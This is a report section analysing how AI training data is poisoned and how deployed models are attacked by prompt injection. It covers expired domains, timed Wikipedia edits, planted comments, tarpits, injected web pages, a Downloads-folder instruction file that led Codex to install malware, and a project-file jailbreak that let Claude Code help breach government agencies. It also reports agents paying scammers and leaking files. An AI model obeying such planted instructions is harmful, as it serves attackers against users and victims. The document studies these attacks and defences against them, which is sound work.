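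In 2022 the team checked ten such lists. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the list, or about 40,000 images. New lists had the same weakness. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

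To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but the researchers returned only error messages. They tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images and leaving the captions unchanged. In 60% of trials, a model trained on that copy misclassified the picture they had chosen.

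The second route goes through Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but model developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia takes twice a month. The snapshot program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given page, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it soon afterwards. The share of malicious edits that get in is the average, over all articles, of:

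(1 if the edit comes before the snapshot, otherwise 0) × (chance that no editor undoes it first)

Editing a Wikipedia article earlier makes an attacker more likely to beat the snapshot, but it also gives editors more time to revert the change. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5% of an attacker's edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would keep an attacker well below these rates. At 6.5%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would need about 3,850 edits, all timed around a single snapshot, because the poisoned text would be corrected before the next one.

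The researchers looked for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose and found none. In the collection they could check most closely, the only suspicious case was a speculator who served advertisements in place of the pictures. They reported the problem to the datasets' maintainers, and by the paper's 2024 version, six datasets had published a hash for each image, a fingerprint computed from the file that lets a user reject anything that has changed. This stops the attack but also rejects many harmless images, because site owners resize and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original files. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested shuffling the order of articles or holding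 each snapshot for a day so that trusted editors have time to undo malicious edits. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't record a change to the snapshots.

If editors accept someone's Wikipedia edits, that person doesn't need to time them to be collected before they are reverted. *Small edits, large models* (2026) documents how language models were influenced by the edits of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that works on the encyclopedia's coverage of animal welfare. Their edits are factual, follow Wikipedia's rules and have survived editorial review, so few people would call them poisoning. A patient attacker with plausible sources could influence models in the same way.

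### Comments on other people's web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how much of that archive an outsider could reach by posting comments on pages that other people own. They multiplied three probabilities:

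P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. In their stored copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with short questions and answers of their own, then ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to extract plain text. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They then applied Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% passed all three. Removing duplicate pages did not change this. Multiplying the three probabilities (3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%) gives about 0.13%.

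At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. But comment sections are easy to recognise, so an attacker could skip pages that lack one. The chance of success would then be about 4% per page, and 6,300 pages would be enough.

This estimate makes the attack look easier than it is, for two reasons. First, Graf and colleagues tried automated posting only on private copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software, because posting on live sites might have harmed people. Nobody knows how many comments would have got past real spam filters and moderators, and fewer than a quarter of the comment pages they catalogued accept comments from people without an account. Second, the comments were short, averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens. The 250 documents that reliably planted a backdoor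 in the experiments of Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to post on more than 200,000 pages to get them.

It is also unclear how much the comments would affect a model. In a separate test, the team trained small models on text that included comments favouring one company over its rival. When these comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained on clean text. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the difference shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

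Outsiders can't get poisoned text into the training data by buying advertising space on other people's pages, even though anyone can buy it on thousands of sites at once. The same researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertiser's text in any of them, because advertisements load after the crawler has copied the page.

### Planted text in real corpora

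These were estimates and simulations. The first direct evidence comes from tools used by people who object to AI companies taking their work. Some run a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) in an endless series of linked pages of generated nonsense. Others use Poison Fountain, which gives crawlers readable text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of such tools into public collections.

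They checked eight websites that people on Reddit had named as serving this material. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three of them in the first half of 2026. Of these, 495 came from the maze of a tarpit called Nepenthes and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five had contributed nothing, for ordinary reasons such as a block on AI crawlers or a page that appears only after a browser runs its code.

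Being in Common Crawl doesn't put a page in a training set, so the researchers also searched part of FineWeb, the filtered corpus to which Hu and colleagues had added their poison. In the two 2025 crawls they searched, Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages. FineWeb contained one. That agrees with their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, which passed 3.0% of the stored Nepenthes pages. They reconstructed the filters of two other public corpora as well:

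| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Stored Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Unselected Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The last row shows how little of the web passes these filters, partly because they keep only English and most of the crawl is in other languages. Poison Fountain's prose passed two of the three more often than the average page did, and its code did better still. Two-thirds of the code samples that the team inspected had errors, yet 93.6% passed the filters that select training data for StarCoder2, a family of code models, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Someone would have to upload the bad code to a public repository before it could reach those filters.

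An outsider with a website can therefore get text into a released corpus, though the quantities are small. If 3% passed, the 495 Nepenthes pages from half a year would yield about 15 documents in FineWeb, so an attacker who wanted 250 in that time would need about 17 such sites. The attacker would need fewer if the pages looked more like articles, as they did in another tarpit on a blogger's site, where 69.1% passed. But in every case that Zhang and colleagues confirmed, the person who planted the text controlled the website. Nobody was trying to plant a backdoor, and the team trained no models on the text, so its effect, if any, is unknown.

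### What stands between the web and the model

Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, stops only a careless attacker. The blogger's tarpit reused a small pool of pages, and removing copies cut its 179 captures to 55. The other two sites generated fresh text and lost 16 of 525 captures. An attacker with a language model can write thousands of versions of the same message.

Quality filters are harder for an attacker to plan for because they differ so much. The same Poison Fountain prose passed C4's filters about 500 times as often as DCLM's. Quality filters also tend to reject text that a machine has optimised to affect a model. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues crafted samples that influence a model indirectly, and an ordinary quality classifier rated every one low quality.

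Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removes most of the more artificial kinds of poison. Garbled text survived in 1.2% of documents and the trigger of a jailbreak backdoor in 6.7%, but plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would probably remove the gibberish backdoor behind the 250-document result. A backdoor taught through plain statements, like the more effective one in the study by Hu and colleagues, might survive, though nobody has tested this.

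Developers also decide how often each source appears in training. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 1.5% of the Pile, an open training corpus from 2020. An attacker who got the same article into both would have had far more influence on BERT than on a model trained on the Pile.

Using data that outsiders can't write to, such as licensed archives and a company's own records, helps only when it replaces material from the web. Adding clean text barely weakens a backdoor that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4 had completely barred AI crawlers by 2024. Those sites are presumably better maintained than average, so the sites still open to crawlers may be easier for outsiders to add text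 to.

Most attackers will know none of these details for a commercial model. They can practice on open corpora, whose developers publish their filters, but this may not help much. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, and the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters assess whole pages, so a comment is probably kept or removed along with the article above it. Not knowing these details matters less to an attacker who would settle for affecting any model than to one targeting a particular company's next release.

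### Smaller sets, where each example counts for more

Almost anyone can get data into a pretraining corpus, and the corpus is nearly impossible to check. Post-training data is harder to poison because, according to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, developers often check it by hand and keep it private. The paper adds that an attacker who can reach post-training data can do more with it than with pretraining data. Hu and colleagues also treat post-training data as usually private and safe.

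An attacker needs very few poisoned examples when the training set is small. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) cites an attack that poisoned 0.1% of a model's instruction-tuning data, the example requests and answers that teach it to follow instructions. When the trigger was present, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 40%. In a set of 50,000 examples, 0.1% is 50, which one person could write in a day or two.

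How an outsider could insert those 50 examples depends on who supplies the data. A leading developer that pays vetted contractors to write its examples is hard to attack from outside, and the most likely attacker is one of the contractors. A small company that downloads a free collection of examples from a public site has roughly the same problem as the users of the image lists, since it trusts whoever controls the files. If a company fine-tunes on its own support conversations, its customers write half of every example and could poison the data that way.

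Feedback is the most exposed of these sources, because the developer asks strangers for it. Suppose a company trains on 100,000 user ratings a month, and an attacker with 100 accounts rates one answer a day from each. The attacker supplies about 3% of the data just by using the product. Outsiders could also submit feedback to the defence that Huang and colleagues attacked and to Gmail's spam filter. It is harder to say whether an attacker could poison a large language model as easily through ratings, because developers rarely disclose how many they use or how they screen them.

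Outsiders can therefore poison some post-training data as well as pretraining data. If a product learns continually from its users, poisoning it can be about as easy as querying it, and takes far fewer examples than a web-scale attack. But when a model is post-trained on vetted examples and then stays fixed, an outsider can practically poison it only through web data.

### What access costs at each stage

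Attacks at the two stages differ little in cost. An attacker could have poisoned part of a major image dataset for $60, and the successful searches for ways past published prompt-injection defences were short. The stages differ much more in how long the attacker waits and what feedback they get.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Wait until the data is collected | What the attacker can check |
|---|---|---|---|
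| Querying a live system | An account, or a way to send the victim a message | None | Often the system's answer |
| Expired domain in an image list | A cheap registration | Until someone next downloads the list | Download requests, in the site's own logs |
| Timed Wikipedia edit | Good timing and accounts that escape a ban | Under three weeks | The published snapshot |
| Comments or pages on the web | Thousands of posts, or several websites | Weeks or months, if a crawler comes at all | The public index of Common Crawl |

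The last column shows that poisoners can get more feedback than is usually assumed. Anyone can look up whether Common Crawl stored a page or whether an edit made it into a snapshot, and then try again if it didn't. After that, the attacker can't track the data. A company has to choose the data, filter it, train a model and release it, which takes months at least, and the attacker learns the result only by testing the finished model. In that time, someone who queries a live system can fail a hundred times and learn from each attempt.

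An attacker who plants data has to wait, but the data keeps working, whereas a jailbreak that works today may fail after the next update. When Carlini and colleagues monitored the 2018 image list, people were still downloading it at least 29 times a month, and each download would have fetched whatever was on the expired domains that day.

The live system is clearly easier to reach than the training data for an attacker who wants a particular result soon. An attacker who doesn't mind which models are affected, or when, has workable ways to get poisoned data into public corpora, and the evidence for them is better than it was in 2023. Outsiders have almost no evidence about whether the private corpora behind the leading commercial models can be poisoned.

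### Following marked documents into a model

A fairly simple experiment could test whether outsiders can get text into a training set. Researchers would invent several hundred trivial facts, such as the names of imaginary garden tools, and publish half of them through the routes an attacker would use: their own websites, comment sections whose owners agree, and public code repositories. They would keep the other half secret for comparison. When a new commercial model came out, they would switch off its web search and test it on both halves. If it did clearly better on the published facts, the planted text had reached the training set, and the results for each route would show which ones work.

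Bouaziz and colleagues designed their crafted samples for a related purpose, to let a data owner test whether a company's model has trained on a collection. The owner adds the samples to the collection and later checks the model for a harmless behaviour that they teach. The main difficulty is that planted text has to look ordinary, since the quality classifier rejected all of these samples. Ordinary text also has a weaker effect on the model, which may not retain a fact that appears only once in its training data. Researchers would therefore need to vary how many documents contain each fact. A negative result could mean either that the filters removed the documents or that the model didn't retain the facts. Running the same test on a model with a public training corpus would help distinguish these explanations, because the researchers could search the corpus for their documents.

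Common Crawl's index gives the address and capture time of every Nepenthes page it stored, so developers could search their own corpora for those pages without having to train a model. Even if a company found none of 1,000 such pages, it would learn that the share of pages of that kind that reach its corpus is very probably below 0.3%.

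## What recorded attacks and practitioner surveys show

Recorded attacks are a check on experiments and estimates, because an attack can be cheap and feasible without anyone having used it. Most of the recent ones took place at deployment, but the quality of the records varies widely. In a few cases, an attacker harmed a real victim. More often, someone found an attack in use but couldn't tell whether it had ever worked. Other records, like EchoLeak, are of demonstrations that only researchers carried out. Press coverage tends not to distinguish the last two kinds, because a security company that finds a malicious page often tests it in its own laboratory and publishes both results together.

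### A jailbreak that led to break-ins

ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish article on a 2026 report by the security company Check Point, describes the clearest case of harm, in which one person used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first. The attacker then wrote instructions about penetration testing into a project file that Claude Code reads as trusted guidance at the start of each session, and Claude adopted them in all later sessions. Over 34 sessions, the attacker typed 1,088 requests, which produced 5,317 commands.

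As this report uses the term, this was a jailbreak, and the victims were the agencies whose networks the model helped the attacker enter. The attacker owned the project and could put anything in the file, so the case is not evidence that a stranger can take over someone else's agent. But it weakens the objection that a jailbreak ends with the session, because the file carried the instructions into every later session and the attacker had to overcome the refusal only once.

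### Injections on live websites

By early July 2026, the cloud security company Zscaler had found two campaigns that used indirect prompt injection on public websites. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the first as a payment scam on a site posing as documentation for a Python library. The site's owner had filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for the library would find it. The owner had also placed text outside the visible page to tell the agent that a missing licence was causing an error and that a $3 key would fix it. The site asked human visitors for the same payment. Zscaler linked it to ten code repositories belonging to the same person, each pointing to a similar site.

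Nobody knows whether any agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, no payment matched the amount the site requested. Zscaler suspects the attacker had used the wallet in earlier scams.

Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox. Two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models paid. No real money was at stake, although Zscaler describes its results as "measurable real-world impact". An agent with unlimited access to a wallet is also an unusually easy target.

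The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to rank it as the official site. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

Two campaigns can't show how common such pages are. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the largest academic count. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 collection for about 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two services that scan internet-connected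 machines brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted these by apparent purpose, and one injection could count under several headings:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce garbage | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Stop reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
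| Run a harmful command | 157 | 24 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

Few of these are the kind of attack that worries a company with an AI assistant. Site operators wrote about 80% of the injections in Common Crawl, usually to target crawlers and scrapers that take their content. At most 170 of the 15,387, or about 1%, tried to steal data or run a harmful command. Comments and other user posts accounted for only 1.8% of those in Common Crawl, so strangers rarely planted text on other people's pages.

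The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that smaller models reading plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

However, a search for stock phrases will mainly find crude attacks. It would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which was worded as an ordinary business request. A careful attacker who hides a harmful step in plausible documentation also has a good chance of going undetected, so the count of 13 attempts at data theft is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

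Google scanned Common Crawl too, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*, which dates the study to April 2026. The scan found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of injections meant to steal data or delete files. Few used advanced methods that researchers had already published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute count, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. The scan left out most social media, because Common Crawl doesn't collect it.

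Microsoft (2026) examined links in email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a lasting preference in an AI assistant's memory. The companies, all real businesses, had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which free tools made easy to add. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft didn't measure how often the prompts worked. It reports that some behaviours seen earlier in its own Copilot no longer occurred.

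Both companies have products to defend or sell. Microsoft's post includes search queries for customers of its Defender security software, and Google's describes its work to protect Gemini. Their counts are still more useful than a single alarming example, and their main finding doesn't help sell security products, because most of the people they caught were advertisers, pranksters or site owners who wanted to keep crawlers away.

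### A planted file on a customer's computer

In October 2026, Forever Security reported a more serious attempt. Its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious package, and the instruction to install it came from a text file in the Downloads folder. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that developers use such files to give coding agents instructions about a project. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, and an operating system that would block an unknown program lets a text file through.

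The file was aimed at OpenAI's Codex and looked like 13 kilobytes of ordinary engineering guidelines. The length helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Forever then tested the file, mostly with a harmless substitute for the malware. If the user had worked in the Downloads folder before and opened Codex there again, Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects ran the attacker's command too.

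One computer had the file, and Forever's software stopped the installation there. The 90% figure comes from a laboratory test under conditions that favour the attacker, since many people never open a coding agent in that folder. Forever doesn't know how the file reached the computer, but its best guess is that it came from a website. Forever also sells the software that caught the file.

Forever's researchers wrote a second file themselves, for Claude Code, that redirected the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server they controlled. It worked about half the time. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* attributes both the malware and the token theft to the file on the customer's computer, which implies that criminals had already stolen tokens this way. In Help Net Security's fuller account, the token theft was the researchers'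 own experiment.

It can also be unclear whether an attack targets a model. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file in a fake coding challenge, which Google's analysts tied to a hacking group they track. The file was in a folder used by Cursor, an AI coding tool, but it takes effect when the editor opens the project. No model has to process the file, so it belongs with ordinary malware.

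Demonstrations suggest that many more attacks of the Forever kind would work if criminals tried them. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added a malicious step to the setup instructions of 500 software projects. AI agents sent private files to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. None of the 15 people who reviewed some of the altered instructions spotted the attack.

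TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes another experiment, in which researchers checked the documentation for AI agents on 6,214 organisations' websites. On 120 of the sites, it pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of these names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when installed. A report came from a Fortune 500 company's network in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The experiment harmed nobody, but it involved real agents, networks and permissions, so it is better evidence than a sandbox test. As with the false PyTorch component, an attacker would only need to claim a name that someone else's instructions already referred to.

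### The Pravda network and live search

Recorded attacks on data collection are fewer and harder to interpret. The attacks on Gmail's spam filter are still among the best examples, because the attackers meant to shift the classifier. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case, but nobody outside the company can tell whether users changed the model. For language models, most discussion has been about the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages.

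The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and the group suspected the sites were meant for the crawlers that gather text for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data to AI developers, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of 450 answers. Some of the questions were neutral, but others assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it, which will have raised the rate.

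*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less in a smaller test of four chatbots. About 5% of answers repeated a false claim, and 8% referred to the network's sites. Most of these references came in answers to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little. The paper concluded that a shortage of good sources explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

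Neither test shows how the text reached the chatbots, which determines whether the attack took place at data collection or deployment. If a developer trained on the articles, this is data poisoning. If the chatbot searched the web and summarised what it found, the parameters are unaffected, and the attack works like a false document in a retrieval store. In NewsGuard's test, 56 answers linked to the network's articles. Live search is by far the more likely source of a working link to a particular article, although a model can recall a web address from training. Answers without a link could have come from either route.

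Live search is therefore the better-supported route, though training can't be excluded. At 500 tokens per article, a year's output would be 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Language filters and deduplication would remove much of that, since the network publishes in many languages and copies heavily. But Graf and colleagues shifted a small model's preference between two companies with 0.001% of its corpus. The corpus may also contain nothing that corrects a false claim about an obscure village or official, which would make the claim similar to a backdoor with a rare trigger.

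Testers could separate the routes by asking about claims published well before the model's training data ended, once with web search on and once with it off. If the false answers disappeared with search off, they would be coming from retrieval, and the developer could fix them by dropping the sites from search results. If they remained, the claims probably entered through training, perhaps from other outlets that repeated them.

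### Artists and activists who poison on purpose

Some people say openly that they want to poison models. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. The changes are hard for people to see, but a model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs starts to draw something else when asked for a dog. Shan and colleagues (2024), who built the tool, reported that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a single subject in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. A training set may contain billions of images, but far fewer show any one subject, so an attack needs fewer altered images than the size of the whole set suggests.

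People downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. The downloads reflect anger among artists, and perhaps attempted poisoning, but they don't measure damage to models. Shan and colleagues tested models they had poisoned themselves. To find an effect on a commercial generator, someone would need to know which Nightshade-altered pictures its developer had collected and how the model would have performed without them, and developers don't usually publish either.

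By August 2026 the protest had spread to text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement whose members hope to make future chatbots too unreliable to use. The tarpits and Poison Fountain belong to the same protest. Its most concrete trace is the single tarpit page that Zhang and colleagues found in FineWeb, which is evidence that the protest's material reached a public corpus but not that any commercial model got worse.

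The activists' goal of degrading models through poisoning is hard to achieve, because the effect seems to depend on the poisoned share of the data, and a few thousand protest pages are a tiny share of the web. Nightshade's narrower aim of spoiling one subject at a time is more realistic, as is the quiet work of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians.

Many of the site owners counted by Khodayari and colleagues have the same grievance, but they responded with prompt injection, writing instructions for crawlers into their pages. Common Crawl stored those pages. An agent might read the instructions while browsing the web, and a developer might later train a model on the stored copies.

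### What practitioners fear

Surveys of people who build and protect these systems give a different ranking from the recorded cases. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack would hurt them most. Data poisoning was the most common answer, well ahead of adversarial examples. The researchers thought Tay's fame might explain this, and one financial company mentioned Tay. Of the 28 organisations, 25 lacked the tools they needed to secure their machine-learning systems.

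The interviewees may have been right to fear poisoning even if it is rare, because they were asked how much damage an attack would do. They were ranking the loss per success in the loss formula and had no reason to consider the number of attempts. Their answers also depend on what they knew, and an organisation without security tools would have had trouble noticing either kind of attack.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about their experience of attacks as well as their concerns, and some reported attacks on systems in use. People who already knew something about machine-learning security judged the threats differently from those who did not, so the answers to such a survey partly reflect training. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), the group surveyed 271 practitioners and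 compared their systems with the assumptions in research on six common attacks. Each kind of attack was possible in some of the systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had access to information that outsiders could rarely get in practice.

These surveys predate the wide use of coding agents, and prompt injection was hardly a concern in 2020. The surveys are good evidence of how security staff thought about classifiers and recommendation systems, but they are too old to serve as a current ranking for a company choosing between data checks and limits on its agents.

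### Why attackers choose cheap methods

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked in industry, explain part of the gap between research and recorded attacks. They argue that attackers use the simplest trick that works. Phishers, for instance, can alter a company's logo by hand to get past a detector that recognises logos. Calculating an optimal change to each pixel would take skill and time and gain them nothing. They recommend that researchers include the money and effort an attack takes when describing threats. Smith and Ingram rely on the paper when they question whether gradient-based attacks are a realistic way into a working system.

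The injections on the web fit this argument well. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, so most people were copying someone else's text. The companies that Microsoft caught could install a ready-made plug-in. Even the payment scam reused one idea across ten repositories and targeted both people and agents for money.

Deployment attacks probably dominate mainly because of what the attacker gets and how soon. Cost alone doesn't explain the difference, because poisoning can be cheap too. Buying expired domains that held part of a major image collection would have cost $60. A thief who wants a $3 payment or a login token can get it the same day by attacking a deployed model, and has no use for a flaw that might appear in next year's model. Poisoning suits attackers with longer-term aims, such as a government with a propaganda budget, an activist, or a spammer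 whose target retrains every month. The recorded and suspected poisoners belong to these groups.

If that is right, the balance will shift as the targets change. An attacker who could expect a hidden flaw to reach thousands of agents with access to money would have more reason to wait. But attackers would have less reason to use poisoning while a planted text file works.

### What goes unrecorded

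Counts of known attacks depend on how easily people notice each kind. Even a failed injection or jailbreak leaves a record on a page, in a mailbox or in the provider's logs, but a dormant backdoor produces no unusual output to log.

Suppose that attackers have planted N backdoors in widely used models, and that each has the same independent chance d of coming to light. The chance of finding no cases on record is:

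P(no recorded cases) = (1 − d)ᴺ

If 20 backdoors had been planted and each had a 1% chance of discovery, the chance of finding none would be about 82%. If nobody had planted any, it would be 100%. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore still give the 20 backdoors a 45% chance after seeing an empty record. This makes an empty record weak evidence that models are clean. It would be better evidence against large-scale poisoning, because with 300 backdoors the chance of finding none falls to about 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a backdoor would be discovered.

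Deployment attacks also go unrecorded. Providers keep their logs private, and a company that loses data through its assistant may prefer not to announce it. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention it, and real attackers can do the same. But some of the imbalance between the stages exists because researchers have searched much harder for injections. They can find injections by scanning public pages for familiar phrases, and security companies have products to stop them.

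Counts of published cases can be misleading. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the number of companies involved at over 50, but Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated. The entry also classifies the attack as "poisoning", although it reaches the assistant through a link and never touches its training data, so someone who sorted incidents by name would count it under data collection instead of deployment.

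A backdoor that an attacker used would leave some record, since the model would have to misbehave for somebody. But language models make mistakes every day, and an engineer who saw a coding agent download a strange script would probably first suspect a bad web page or an ordinary error. Few users have the access needed to check the training data. The developer might block that one behaviour and stop investigating without learning that someone had planted it.

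## Which attacks can be detected and repaired

How long an attack does harm depends on how soon someone notices it and how long the repair takes. A provider can often block an attack on a live system without changing the model. Developers can try to remove poisoned data before training, search the trained model for effects of the poisoning, or limit what the model can do in use.

### Filtering the training data

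Two numbers describe a data filter. Recall is the share of poisoned documents it removes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean documents it removes by mistake. If an attacker plants N documents and m of them are enough for the attack to work, the filter needs:

recall > 1 − m/N

In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough for an attack to succeed and 100 were too few, with nothing tested in between. If those thresholds hold and an attacker plants 2,500 documents, a filter has to remove more than 90% of them, and perhaps as many as 96%, to stop the attack. If the attacker plants 25,000, the filter needs a recall between 99% and 99.6%. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall.

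Some filters catch most poisoned examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for datasets that pair images with text. Its recall was at least 90.0% on each of 19 poisoned datasets, while three earlier filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. However, its false-alarm rate reached 16.2% on one dataset. If the 250-document figure also applied to such data, a recall of 90.0% would leave the attacker with just enough poisoned examples.

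In a large corpus, even a low false-alarm rate can make an attack hard to notice. If 2,500 of 260 million documents are poisoned, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate removes 2,375 poisoned documents and about 2.6 million clean ones. A developer can tolerate losing 1% of the corpus, but fewer than one in a thousand of the removed documents is poisoned, so someone reading a sample of them would probably never learn of the attack.

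The filters that developers already run are designed to remove bad writing, but poison can be well written. Zhang and colleagues ran the DCLM corpus's quality classifier on text from Poison Fountain, the tool that feeds crawlers deliberate errors. The classifier rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of English pages from the raw crawl. DCLM's full set of filters rejected nearly all of Poison Fountain's prose, presumably because of its other rules. The team also compared three sets of poison from published attacks with clean versions of the same data, and the filters kept the two versions at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. A perplexity filter, which removes improbable text, reacted slightly to a rare-word trigger, but the published pipelines omit that filter.

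Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a developer to check every example, but even that may not catch the poisoned ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on crowdsourced examples, about 2% of them poisoned. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences of this kind and concluded that poisoning can survive such defences. In the setting most favourable to the defender, the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what its target was.

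### Rewriting the training text

A developer who can't tell which examples are poisoned can rewrite all of them. Halloran and Bhatt tested this on fine-tuning data. For each example, their program finds similar ones in a trusted collection, gives them to a language model alongside the original, and prompts it for a safe rewrite. The developer then trains only on the rewrites.

They tried five backdoors on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

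| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Extra training term that makes the model's layers more consistent | 68.6% |
| Replacing suspicious words as the finished model writes | 49.0% |
| Rewriting without trusted examples | 40.2% |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% |

Rewriting with trusted examples did not lower the models' average scores on standard benchmarks. In a timing test, it added 38.5% to total running time, while replacing words during use added 619%.

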